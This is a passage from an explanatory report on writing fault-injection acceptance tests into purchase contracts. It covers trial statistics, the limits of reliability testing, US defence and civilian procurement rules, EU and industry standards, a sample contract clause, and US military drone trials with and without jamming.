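The next table uses the invented fault profile for the parcel robot. The buyer has time for 60 trials, divides them roughly in proportion to how often each fault occurs, and sees no failures.

| Fault | Times per 1,000 hours | Trials passed | Share mishandled, at most | Mishandled per 1,000 hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 40 | 24 | 12% | 4.7 |
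| Data link lost | 30 | 18 | 15% | 4.6 |
| Position wrong | 25 | 15 | 18% | 4.5 |
| Camera dirty | 4 | 2 | 78% | 3.1 |
| Scanner misaligned | 0.9 | 1 | 95% | 0.9 |
| Wheel sensor stuck | 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 0.1 |

Together, the 60 trials support a limit of about 5 mishandled faults per 1,000 hours. Adding up the last column gives about 18, which is far too pessimistic because a robot that was at its worst on every fault would almost certainly have failed at least one trial.

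Most of the uncertainty in this total comes from the three common faults, because they occur so often. The buyer has learned almost nothing about how the robot handles the rare faults. Two passes are compatible with a robot that mishandles 78% of dirty cameras, which would be about 930 failures a year in a fleet of 100 robots working 3,000 hours each.

A sensible way to divide the trials is by frequency multiplied by harm. If a stuck wheel sensor is likely to do 100 times as much damage as low sun, its frequency counts as 10 per 1,000 hours instead of 0.1, and it gets five or six of the 60 trials. The arithmetic is harder once some trials fail. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) covers confidence limits for coverage when testers sample faults class by class.

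### Buyer's risk and vendor's risk

A test can pass a bad product, which is the buyer's risk, or fail a good one, which is the vendor's risk. In statistics textbooks, these are called consumer's risk and producer's risk.

Requiring 59 passes out of 59 protects the buyer well, because a robot with 95% coverage has only a 5% chance of passing. But a robot with 99% coverage, which the buyer would be glad to have, has a 45% chance of failing at least once. A vendor who understands this will refuse the test or raise the price. Allowing some failures in a longer test reduces the vendor's risk without increasing the buyer's.

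| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a robot with 95% coverage passes | Chance that a robot with 99% coverage fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 24% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 13% |
| 181 | 4 | 5% | 4% |

The allowance should cover only mild failures, such as a late alarm, because few buyers would accept a robot that knocked over the dummy four times, regardless of the statistics.

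After a failure, the vendor may ask to start again. If the buyer allows up to three attempts at the 59-trial test, the chance that a robot with 95% coverage eventually passes rises from 5% to 14%. Adding trials to a finished test because the result was disappointing also raises this chance. Snyder and colleagues describe adding trials in this way as a common practice that invalidates the statistics.

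### Stopping early

A sequential test lets the parties look at the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is clear enough. The standard method, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far. Here, one hypothesis is that coverage is 95% (bad) and the other is that it is 99% (good).

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each pass, multiply the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, because a bad robot is slightly less likely to pass.
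3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.05/0.01 = 5.
4. Accept the robot if the ratio falls to 1/19, and reject it if the ratio reaches 19. These limits keep both risks at about 5%.

A robot that never fails is accepted after 72 trials, and each failure adds about 39 more. Two failures in the first eight trials lead to rejection. On average, a good robot needs about 107 trials and a bad one about 64, compared with 181 in the fixed test with similar risks. A robot whose true coverage is about 97% could need many more trials, so the contract needs a maximum number of trials and a rule for what happens if the robot reaches it.

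Sequential tests also help a buyer choose between two vendors. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing between success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials of each product. Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test for such comparisons that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

Scoring each trial in more detail can further reduce the number of trials needed. In one case reported in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, testers needed 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference, but only 18 with a continuous score. For the delivery robot, the buyer could record how far from the dummy it stopped. This helps to show which robot usually leaves more room. It is less useful for estimating how often a robot hits the dummy, since a robot with a good average distance may still have a few collisions.

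### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

For aircraft controls, regulators and engineers often require less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, though proving that a system meets this limit is difficult. Littlewood and Strigini consider the limit reasonable, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

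*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

Using redundant sensors avoids the long test only if their failures can be assumed to be independent. If the camera and the laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million times. But they can fail together, for example in thick fog. Butler and Finelli argued that, for separately written programs, the only convincing way to establish how often they fail together is to test for joint failures, which takes as long as the test that redundancy was meant to avoid. They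 cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what somebody with no prior opinion of a product could conclude from *t₀* hours without a failure. The chance of a further *t* hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. A fleet that runs 2 million hours a year has only a 0.05% chance of getting through the year without a failure. Evidence from similar products or a good development process justifies more confidence, but usually not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

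*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) stood by the argument but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into it. What a test can establish depends on the system and on how much testing the buyer can afford. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator and the test oracle were right. For example, a vendor could run the 5,990 blocked-camera trials overnight in simulation, but they would provide little evidence if the simulated dirt didn't behave like real dirt.

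Tate (2019) makes a related argument in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation that advises the Pentagon. Tate is concerned more with the variety of situations than with the number of hours. An autonomous system interprets its surroundings, weighs its goals and may continue to learn after delivery, so no test programme can cover every decision it might face. Tate proposes licensing such systems as states license drivers, for specified conditions that expand as evidence accumulates. Testers would also record why the system acted as it did, so that if a vehicle hits a tree, they can tell whether it failed to detect the tree, failed to recognise it or planned a bad path.

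A buyer can easily adopt the first part, for instance by accepting the delivery robot only for daylight routes at first. The second part requires the vendor's logs, and even with them it would be hard to confirm that a neural network acted for the right reason.

### How far fault injection helps

At one blockage per 1,000 hours, a robot would have to work for about 59,000 hours to experience 59 blocked cameras naturally. With fault injection, an engineer can produce them in ten hours by taping over the camera. Together with the known blockage rate, the results support the limit of one hazardous event per 20,000 hours, which ten hours of ordinary driving could not do.

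The gain is large but limited. Showing that blocked cameras cause fewer than one hazardous event per billion hours would require demonstrating 99.9999% coverage, which would take about 3 million passes. For a slow delivery robot, a much weaker claim may be enough.

The calculation also covers only the injected faults. Farooqui and Sangchoolie consider exhaustive fault injection impractical, so some faults will always go untested. If one of those occurs once per 20,000 hours and the robot never handles it correctly, the fleet will have another 100 hazardous events a year. Trials with tape will not reveal that fault, however many are run.

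Ordinary operation can reveal such faults, but slowly. To support a claim that unlisted faults cause less than one hazardous event per 20,000 hours, the robots would have to run for about 60,000 hours in total without such an event. Fifty robots working 12 hours a day would need 100 days.

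## Writing the test into a purchase contract

A buyer can run these trials only if the vendor agrees to them. General sales law helps a little. Under section 2-513 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, a buyer of goods may normally inspect them in any reasonable manner before paying. The buyer bears the cost but can recover it from the seller after rejecting goods that do not match the contract. It is unclear whether taping over a robot's camera counts as a reasonable inspection. If the contract doesn't mention blocked cameras, the vendor can argue that a robot which hits a dummy with its lens taped still matches the contract. Software that a vendor provides as a service may not count as goods. The buyer therefore needs a clause covering these trials, and several existing documents contain parts of one.

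### Defence documents

The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, in force since December 2024, comes close to describing a held-out test, one whose contents the vendor has not seen. Testers share one set of test data with the developers so that both evaluate the model in the same way. They keep a second set, the "independent test dataset", to themselves. This set must not overlap with the other data, and it must represent operational conditions and "allow for the potential for spurious or erroneous inputs". The manual doesn't specify the kinds of error, their severity or their number, so two corrupted images among ten thousand would arguably be enough. A buyer who borrows this wording should therefore attach a fault profile.

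The manual also requires the programme manager to give testers the relevant trained models and data. For some other kinds of access, the testing organisations only advise on what the contract should require from the vendor, so the contract may omit items that are useful for fault injection. These include interface control documents, which specify the signals that pass between components, and emulations, which imitate components in software. To feed a drone a false speed, a tester has to know which message carries the speed and in what format. With an emulated motor, a tester can repeat a failure many times without damaging hardware.

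These rules bind the department, but its vendors must follow them only where their contracts require it. The manual also excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover agents like the retailer's.

The text of the manual seems not to have changed. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's training university for buyers, records changes to other acquisition policies up to April 2026 but appears to list none to this one. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a watchdog's finding that, after staff cuts at the office responsible for the manual, weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office has also taken all its public reports off its website, and that two members of Congress have demanded an explanation.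 The requirement to withhold test data still stands, but fewer people are left to apply it, and outside buyers can learn less from the results.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers fault injection under the name "failure path testing". Testers create conditions that could make the system fail, such as invalid inputs, slow networks, lost database connections and exhausted memory. They then check whether the system reports the error, recovers or degrades gracefully. The guidebook recommends automating these tests and repeating them after every change to the code.

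The guidebook also describes a test user interface, a control panel that lets testers alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override the control algorithms. The panel should record data and include an emergency stop. According to the guidebook, such an interface is expensive to build, and injected faults may not capture the complexity of real conditions. Adding one to a finished product would also be much harder, so a buyer who wants one should ask for it before development starts. The guidebook is not a directive and does not cover commercial systems that are not meant for military use, so a civilian buyer can copy from it but cannot require a vendor to follow it.

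### US civilian purchases

Federal agencies have stronger support in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It applies to contracts solicited on or after 30 September 2025. It excludes national security systems, intelligence agencies and common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors.

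Before awarding a contract, agencies must test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let them continue testing afterwards, and the vendor must give them the access and time they need. Agencies must test with data they have defined themselves, which the vendor should not be able to see. If an agency lets the vendor run the tests, it must monitor the tests closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

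Under M-25-22, test data should be as similar as possible to the data the system will meet in use. The memorandum doesn't mention faults, and this rule could keep them out of the test because most of that data is normal. The parcel robot in the invented fault profile meets 100 faults in about 3,000 trips over 1,000 hours, so a representative sample of 150 trips would contain about five. An agency that wants to know how the robot handles each fault has to add more faults deliberately and say so in the solicitation. The memorandum was apparently still current in mid-2026, since OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), a database entry dated July, describes no replacement.

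A second memorandum, M-26-04, covers language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), as it is titled, tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. The defence manual, by contrast, lets testers seek a model's weights. Most buyers can do without the weights. A tester needs them to flip bits inside a neural network, as STAFI did with openpilot, but not to tape over a lens or corrupt a tool's reply.

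M-26-04 is mainly about political bias, but it also requires language models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Agencies should mark the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. An agency could reasonably cite the uncertainty requirement to justify AgentCheck's tests with contradictory tool replies, although Vought doesn't suggest it. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

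GSA, the agency that runs many government-wide purchasing contracts, has drafted a clause that would allow secret tests. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general. It would have let the government test a product at any time without disclosing its methods, and suspend or terminate the contract if the product failed, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The revised draft of June 2026 covers only language models. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the government would still run unannounced tests, and would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it used biased results as grounds for action against the vendor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause,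 Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the vendor would also get written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination.

These tests concern bias and truthfulness, but a fault-injection clause could use the same procedure. GSA's proposal was still a draft when the comment period closed on 3 August (GSA, 2026). GSA may adopt it through formal rulemaking, a quicker deviation from its existing rules, or both, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026).

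### Duties on manufacturers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" inside the system or in its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but sets no test or pass rate. Article 13 adds that the instructions for use must state the level of robustness the provider tested and any known circumstances that could reduce it. A buyer can therefore read about the provider's tests, but neither article gives the buyer a right to repeat them.

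The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A shop's refund agent is not among the listed uses, and the Act leaves road vehicles mostly to vehicle-approval law. A buyer who wants this level of resilience in 2026 has to require it in the contract.

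ISO 26262 recommends fault injection more strongly for components whose failure would be more dangerous. The standard also requires companies that develop a component together to sign a development interface agreement, which divides the work between customer and supplier and lists the documents they will exchange. The customer is usually a carmaker buying brakes or a control computer. A taxi company buying finished cars is not a party to such an agreement, but could model its own contract on one. The current edition of the standard dates from 2018, and ISO has been preparing a third.

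UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Koopman, who argued early for fault injection in driverless cars, led the drafting, and the third edition came out in 2023. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. An independent assessor checks the safety case, including how it deals with faults, but the standard does not set a minimum coverage. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A buyer could ask for the safety case and the assessor's report, then inject some of the faults that the vendor claims the product can handle.

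### What the contract has to settle

The terms depend on the product, as the two running examples show.

| Term | Parcel robot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access to injection points | The outside of every sensor, and the format of the sensor messages | Every tool connection, the agent's memory and the language model's replies |
| Frozen version | Software, maps and speed settings | Language model, standing instructions and the software around the model |
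| Likely damage during the test | Scratched lenses and collisions | Real payments and emails |
| Changes that call for a retest | A new camera or new perception software | A new model, or a new way of reporting tool errors to it |

The vendor should know the categories of fault in advance but not the individual faults. For the parcel robot, the contract might state that the buyer will block between 25% and 75% of one camera for up to a minute, on dry pavement. The buyer would not disclose the shape of the patch, the street or the time. The vendor can then design for the category and set a price, but cannot prepare for one particular patch. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, similarly asked GSA for a fixed, high-level description of the benchmarks when the contract is signed.

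The vendor also needs protection against a buyer who changes the faults after seeing the product's weaknesses. Before delivery, the buyer can give a sealed list of the faults to a third party or send the vendor a hash of the list, which is a short code calculated from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but it will no longer match if the buyer later alters the list.

A hash can also identify the frozen version of the software. If a buyer tests one robot and buys fifty, somebody should check that the other forty-nine have software with the same hash and cameras of the same model. For an agent, the contract should name an exact version of the language model, because a name like "the latest model" can refer to different software from one month to the next.

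The buyer has the most reason to make the test hard but may not have the skill to run it. The vendor does, but wants to pass, so an independent laboratory is a sensible compromise for an expensive purchase. The buyer should choose the laboratory from a list both sides have approved, because one chosen and paid by the vendor may be reluctant to upset a regular customer. For a small purchase, the buyer can run the test with the vendor watching, and both can keep a video of every trial.

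Responsibility for damage should follow the agreed severity limits. The vendor should pay for the robot if it drives into a wall with a half-covered lens, when the vendor had agreed that it could handle that fault. The buyer should pay if the buyer covers every sensor at once when the contract allows only one. To reduce the damage, the guidebook suggests what it calls runtime assurance, in which a separate, simpler controller watches the robot and takes over before it does something dangerous. The laboratory should count every takeover as a failure, since the delivered robot may not have that controller. The contract also needs to require insurance for injuries, and the laboratory should keep people out of the test area.

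The contract should base the remedy on how severe the failure is. A late alarm might justify a repair or a lower price, while a collision with the dummy should let the buyer reject the product. The buyer should also hold back a substantial part of the price until the product passes, because a vendor that has already spent the money may be unable to refund it.

The following clause is a starting point for the parcel robot, and a lawyer would need to adapt it.

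> 1. Before paying the last 40% of the price, the Buyer may have the Laboratory test one delivered Robot of the Buyer's choice for up to five working days.
> 2. Annex A lists the categories of fault, the limits on their severity and duration, and the required response to each. The Buyer chooses the individual faults within those limits and gives the Laboratory a sealed list before delivery. The Vendor receives the list after the test.
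> 3. The Vendor shall provide the access and documents listed in Annex B and shall not change the Robot's software, maps or settings during the test.
> 4. The Robot passes if, in 142 trials, it has no serious failure and at most two minor failures, as Annex A defines them.
> 5. If the Robot fails, the Vendor has 30 days to correct it, and the Laboratory then repeats the whole test with new faults. If the Robot fails again, the Buyer may return all the Robots for a full refund.
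> 6. The Buyer pays for the first test and the Vendor for the second.
> 7. The Vendor pays for damage to the Robot from faults within the limits in Annex A, and the Buyer pays for damage from other faults.
> 8. The Vendor shall give 30 days' notice of any update. Before accepting it, the Buyer may repeat all or part of the test, and may refuse the update if it fails.

The number of trials allows for the second attempt. A robot with 95% coverage has about a 2.5% chance of passing 142 trials with at most two failures. If the vendor returns it unimproved, its chance of passing at least one of the two tests is about 5%, the buyer's risk used earlier. A robot with 99% coverage has a 17% chance of failing the first test and about a 3% chance of failing both, if all its failures are minor. At ten minutes per trial, each test takes about 24 hours, or three working days. The other two days allow for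 delays caused by rain or by tape falling off.

Annex A should also limit the number of needless stops on trips without a fault, because the 142 trials cover only trips with one.

### Updates after acceptance

Updates may soon replace the accepted version. If a vendor updates its robots every month, a strict reading of the clause would require twelve tests a year, or about 280 hours of trials. Few buyers would pay for that, so paragraph 8 lets them repeat only part of the test.

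Existing documents leave the details to the parties. The defence manual has programme managers define in advance which changes trigger new testing. It lists new sensors and data feeds as reasons to evaluate a system again. M-25-22 encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one doesn't meet them. GSA's revised draft would require 30 days' notice before a planned change of language model, and notice within seven days of finding that a change has made the outputs worse.

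The contract should list the parts of the product that require a full test when changed, instead of relying on the vendor to describe an update as major or minor. It is common to test major updates fully and minor ones briefly, but the two can be hard to tell apart. A vendor might well call moving an error message a minor change, despite the large effect that Woo and colleagues found.

A brief test reliably catches only large drops in coverage. If an update lowers a robot's coverage from 99% to 90%, the robot has a 12% chance of passing all 20 trials, and if coverage falls only to 95%, that chance is 36%. The brief test should also include any fault that the product failed to handle until the vendor fixed it, because a later update can undo the fix.

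Software agents take much less work to retest, since a proxy can inject hundreds of faults overnight without anybody resetting a scene. The retailer could run 200 faults every night on a test copy of the agent. If coverage fell from 95% to 85%, the agent would pass about 170 times instead of 190, a bigger drop than chance is likely to produce. Nightly tests would also reveal unannounced changes.

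Going back to an old version is possible only if it still exists, and the company that supplies its language model may have withdrawn that model. The contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the accepted version available for an agreed period, or to say beforehand that it can't. An urgent security repair shouldn't have to wait 30 days. The buyer can let the vendor install it at once and run the test afterwards.

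### Vendors' objections

Vendors worry about trade secrets. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, objects in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that rules on exporting data could force its members to reveal proprietary data models and the internal design of their systems. Vendors could raise the same objection to disclosing the format of a robot's sensor messages. The objection is weak for tests with tape, lamps and corrupted tool replies, because the buyer sees only how the product behaves. It is stronger when the tester needs to change messages inside the machine.

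An independent laboratory can receive the message formats under a confidentiality agreement and report only the results. Alternatively, the vendor can place the software and documents in escrow with a third party, who releases them only in agreed circumstances, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or a dispute over a failed test. The deposit is of little use if nobody else can run the software, so the laboratory should install it once to check.

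Many vendors also don't control the language model in their product. The Coalition points out that its members often learn of a change only when the model's developer publishes release notes, and have no power to demand earlier warning. It wants vendors to be required to give notice only of changes they know about or could reasonably discover. That limit is fair for notice, but a vendor can run fault tests every night as easily as the retailer can, so it could reasonably discover many changes. The buyer can also corrupt a tool's reply without the model developer's help.

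The cost of testing as a share of the purchase price depends mainly on the size of the order. Suppose a laboratory charges £1,500 a day and a robot costs £30,000. Three days of testing would add 0.3% to the price of fifty robots but 15% to the price of one. Buyers can also reasonably test less when less is at stake. In *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggests separating incidental uses of AI from supporting uses and from core uses, in which the AI makes decisions or produces the contracted work directly. By that standard, an agent that issues refunds needs the full test, while one that drafts replies for a clerk to approve could have a shorter one.

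Vendors may also call the faults unfair. EPIC, a US privacy group, and its partners criticized GSA's draft, warning that undefined requirements would give the government wide discretion to decide whether a model complied. A buyer who wrote only that the robot must "handle sensor faults safely" would have the same discretion, and a vendor would be right to refuse. Severity limits based on a survey of the buyer's routes answer most of this objection, especially if the vendor can inspect the survey. If the parties disagree about whether a fault was within the limits, the laboratory can decide from its photographs and logs.

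Some vendors will still say that a fault within the limits could never happen, as the robot arm's developers did before they accidentally triggered the ASTAA bug. A vendor should raise this objection while negotiating Annex A, when it can still ask for evidence of how often the fault occurs.

Small firms have the best case against individual tests. A large vendor can send engineers and spare robots to every customer, but a company with twelve employees may not be able to. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, asked GSA for lighter compliance duties and a phased timetable. A private buyer could also phase in its test, using the results only as information in the first year and tying payment to them from the second.

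Shared results would help more. If ten customers each ran 142 trials, the vendor would have to support 1,420. If one laboratory ran the 142 trials on common faults and each customer added 20 for the conditions at its own site, the total would be 342. The US government has taken some steps in this direction. Under M-25-22, contracts must not stop agencies from sharing information internally about how a vendor tests its product and what it finds. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the congressional watchdog GAO, urges agencies to collect and apply lessons from their purchases. GSA has also arranged for CAISI to help it evaluate models and test them in real federal workflows. A standard test would also suit federal buyers because OMB is examining customised contracts more closely, according to GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings*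 (2026), so an official may find it easier to use an established clause than to defend a new one.

Shared results are valid only for the version the laboratory tested. A vendor could also commission several tests and circulate only the best result. To prevent this, the laboratory can publish a notice before each test and report the outcome whether or not the product passes. It should publish scores for each category of fault but keep the individual faults secret so it can reuse them for the next customer.

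## Military drone purchases tested with and without jamming

Two recent US military programmes tied drone purchases to field trials. Project Artemis tested long-range attack drones under jamming, but no military office had agreed to buy them. The Drone Dominance Program ordered about 30,000 drones after a trial that apparently had no jamming, then announced that the next trial would include it.

A jammer transmits strong radio signals on the frequencies a drone uses, so that the drone can't pick out the signals it needs, such as its pilot's commands or those from GPS and other navigation satellites. In a jamming test, the interference is the fault and the drone's antennas are the injection point.

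### Project Artemis in Alaska

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, ran the Artemis project after Congress asked for cheap one-way drones that could operate despite jamming. A one-way drone destroys itself when it hits its target. DIU's *Four Companies Selected To Provide Long-Range, One-Way Unmanned Platforms Prototypes for Evaluation* (2025) reports that the unit chose four companies from 165 proposals. The drones had to fly at least 50 km and keep working without satellite navigation or a steady data link.

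In June 2025, two of the four companies, AeroVironment and Dragoon, tested their prototypes for four days near Fairbanks, Alaska. The other two, both US software firms with Ukrainian partners, were to test theirs in Ukraine.

AeroVironment had designed its Red Dragon drone to navigate without satellites. According to Stockman in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any*, one at first failed to launch. Another crashed into a mountain after its navigation failed under jamming, narrowly missing the soldiers operating the jammers. One Red Dragon flew a long way and hit a target using GPS, but none hit a target once GPS was blocked.

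Dragoon's drone, Sender, had engine trouble and then navigation problems. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) reports that on the second day the drone flew past its target, crashed and caught fire. On the last day it recognised an armoured personnel carrier and dived into it. The carrier was not the intended target, but the hit counted as a success.

Neither drone performed well under electronic warfare, the military term for jamming and similar measures. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project for DIU, told Albon that he couldn't yet separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs. Albon's article, *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025), reports that the event was the first test outside a laboratory for most of the companies there, some of which brought only radios.

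Flights without jamming would have helped to separate the causes of failure. Red Dragon scored one hit with GPS and none without it, which suggests that losing GPS mattered, but neither journalist gives the number of flights, and the drone also failed in other ways. Jamming is an unlikely explanation for Sender's engine trouble. A buyer should therefore check that a product can complete its mission with no fault injected before paying for jammers and a test range.

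An acceptance test should count a hit on the wrong vehicle as a serious failure, because in combat that vehicle might belong to friendly troops. Counting it as a success may be reasonable for a prototype, since Sender had at least found and struck a vehicle.

A company that met its contract's requirements would receive a "success memo", which lets any defence office that wants the drone move quickly to a production contract. In July 2025 DIU was still looking for an office to take over the project, so a company that passed every test might still not get an order.

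### Checking that the jamming reached the drone

The jamming equipment had problems too. Soldiers set up six tall jammers on a mountaintop, some designed more than a decade earlier, and these had "hardly any effect", according to Stockman. Newer equipment in backpacks did no better. Nobody tried a large gun-shaped jammer because, one man said, "That thing never worked." By the fourth day the soldiers had learned to use their equipment better, and a suitcase-sized box called a Magpie worked particularly well.

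The companies were also improving their drones between flights, so both the drones and the jamming changed during the trial. If a drone flew well on the first day and badly on the fourth, the reason might only be that the jammers had started working in between.

The tester has to verify that the fault reached the system. For a software agent, a log shows whether the proxy changed a tool's reply. Radio interference is harder to check, because a jammer can run at full power and still barely affect the drone. If the pilot and the jammer transmit on the same frequencies with similar antennas and a clear line of sight, the strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal at the drone is

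J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²,

where P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. Suppose the jammer transmits 10 watts and the pilot 1 watt. When the drone is 5 km from the pilot and 1 km from the jammer, the jamming is 10 × 25 = 250 times as strong as the pilot's signal. When the drone is 200 metres from the pilot and 2 km from the jammer, the jamming is only a tenth as strong. A hill in between or a jammer tuned to the wrong frequencies can reduce it to almost nothing.

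Ineffective jamming makes a drone look better than it is. Suppose a drone completes 90% of its missions without jamming and 20% with it. If the jamming reaches the drone on only half of the flights that the tester records as jammed, the measured success rate under jamming is 55%.

A radio receiver on the drone can record how strong the jamming was throughout the flight, and the drone's log may show when it lost its satellite signal. Testers can also fly a cheap drone known to be vulnerable to jamming along the same route. If that drone flies normally, the jamming is too weak to test any other drone. This check serves the same purpose as giving a red team a copy of an agent with one safeguard switched off.

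The Archer, a small piloted quadcopter from the Californian company Neros, shows why such records matter. At the Alaska event, it hovered about 10 feet above the soldiers despite their jamming equipment. Much of that equipment was ineffective, so the hover alone proves little. But Stockman adds that the Archer's radio changed frequency every time the soldiers tried to jam it, which suggests some of the jamming reached it.

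Testers of anti-drone equipment have begun taking such measurements. The U.S. Army's *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* describes a 2026 exercise in which testers applied common test standards for the first time and recorded the equipment's performance with instruments. A drone buyer could use the results to choose jammers that work.

### Why realistic jamming is hard to arrange

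The signals that disrupt a drone can also disrupt aircraft, radios and mobile phones. Programmes that want to interfere with GPS or communications need approval under the rules of the Defense Department, the aviation regulator (FAA) and the communications regulator (FCC). Emeneker said the Alaskan range was the only place where the organisers could get permission to jam drones in flight.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that a year later, Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who oversaw testing for the Drone Dominance Program, told companies that government and commercial ranges still faced tight limits on jamming. He offered no quick solution. In a notice listed by FedOps, the government seeks a new high-powered GPS jammer because current ones are limited in how well they reproduce wartime conditions. Many vendors may therefore first test against a jammer at the buyer's trial,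 and that jammer may be weaker than an enemy's.

A shielded room avoids the need for most of these permissions, but a drone can't fly a 10 km mission in one.

### Gauntlet I

The Drone Dominance Program is a $1.1 billion plan to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones after a series of competitions called Gauntlets. Twenty-six manufacturers competed in the first, held at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. Soldiers flew about 800 sorties after roughly two hours of training on each drone. Eleven companies then shared orders for about 30,000 drones, worth up to $150 million.

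Official statements do not make clear whether the scored missions included jamming. *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (West and Metz, 2026), written testimony submitted to the Senate shortly before the event, said that the use of anti-drone measures would "increase" in later phases, which could mean from zero or from a low level. Trade press reports are more definite. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes the long-distance mission as taking place in a "non-jamming environment". Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* says the event explicitly did not test resistance to anti-drone measures.

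This fits the account that Travis Metz, the programme's head, gives in Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. The only radio difficulty he mentions was accidental, caused by pine trees along the route. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable coped well with the trees because they don't need a radio link. The winner, Skycutter, flew one and scored 99.3 points, while Neros came second with 87.5.

The scores combined mission results with the soldiers' opinions and each company's ability to manufacture at scale. Officials called the leaderboard "a snapshot" of performance on particular missions, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

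Buying 30,000 drones without testing them under jamming can reasonably be defended for a first order. The programme wanted to get factories running and troops training quickly, drones used for training don't need to resist jamming, and a harder test was planned for six months later. But parts shortages then slowed the deliveries (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Chris Bonzagni, a consultant who helped to run the Alaska trial, said that many of the American drones first sent to Ukraine failed because they were outdated or easy to jam. A unit that takes the newly bought drones to war should therefore treat their resistance to jamming as unknown.

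### Gauntlet II

The official request to vendors, S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), called performance under jamming and without satellite navigation "paramount". It split the competition into long-range strikes of up to about 20 km and close-quarters attacks inside buildings and tunnels. Vendors knew these categories in advance but not the full scenarios, and the government kept its scoring method secret.

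In June 2026, 49 companies brought 79 systems to a qualifying event at Camp Grayling, Michigan, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. The vendors' own pilots flew the drones. A close-quarters drone had to enter a building through a window and reach the next room amid radio interference like that of a city. A long-range drone had to fly at least 10 km with a training payload, and the request does not mention jamming for this requirement. Testers were to fly fibre-optic drones with and without the cable, which is a good way to check for a working backup.

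In late summer, nineteen companies went on to the main event at Fort Carson, Colorado, where soldiers flew the drones. Metz had said beforehand that an anti-drone task force would act as a red team, jamming control links and denying satellite navigation throughout the missions.

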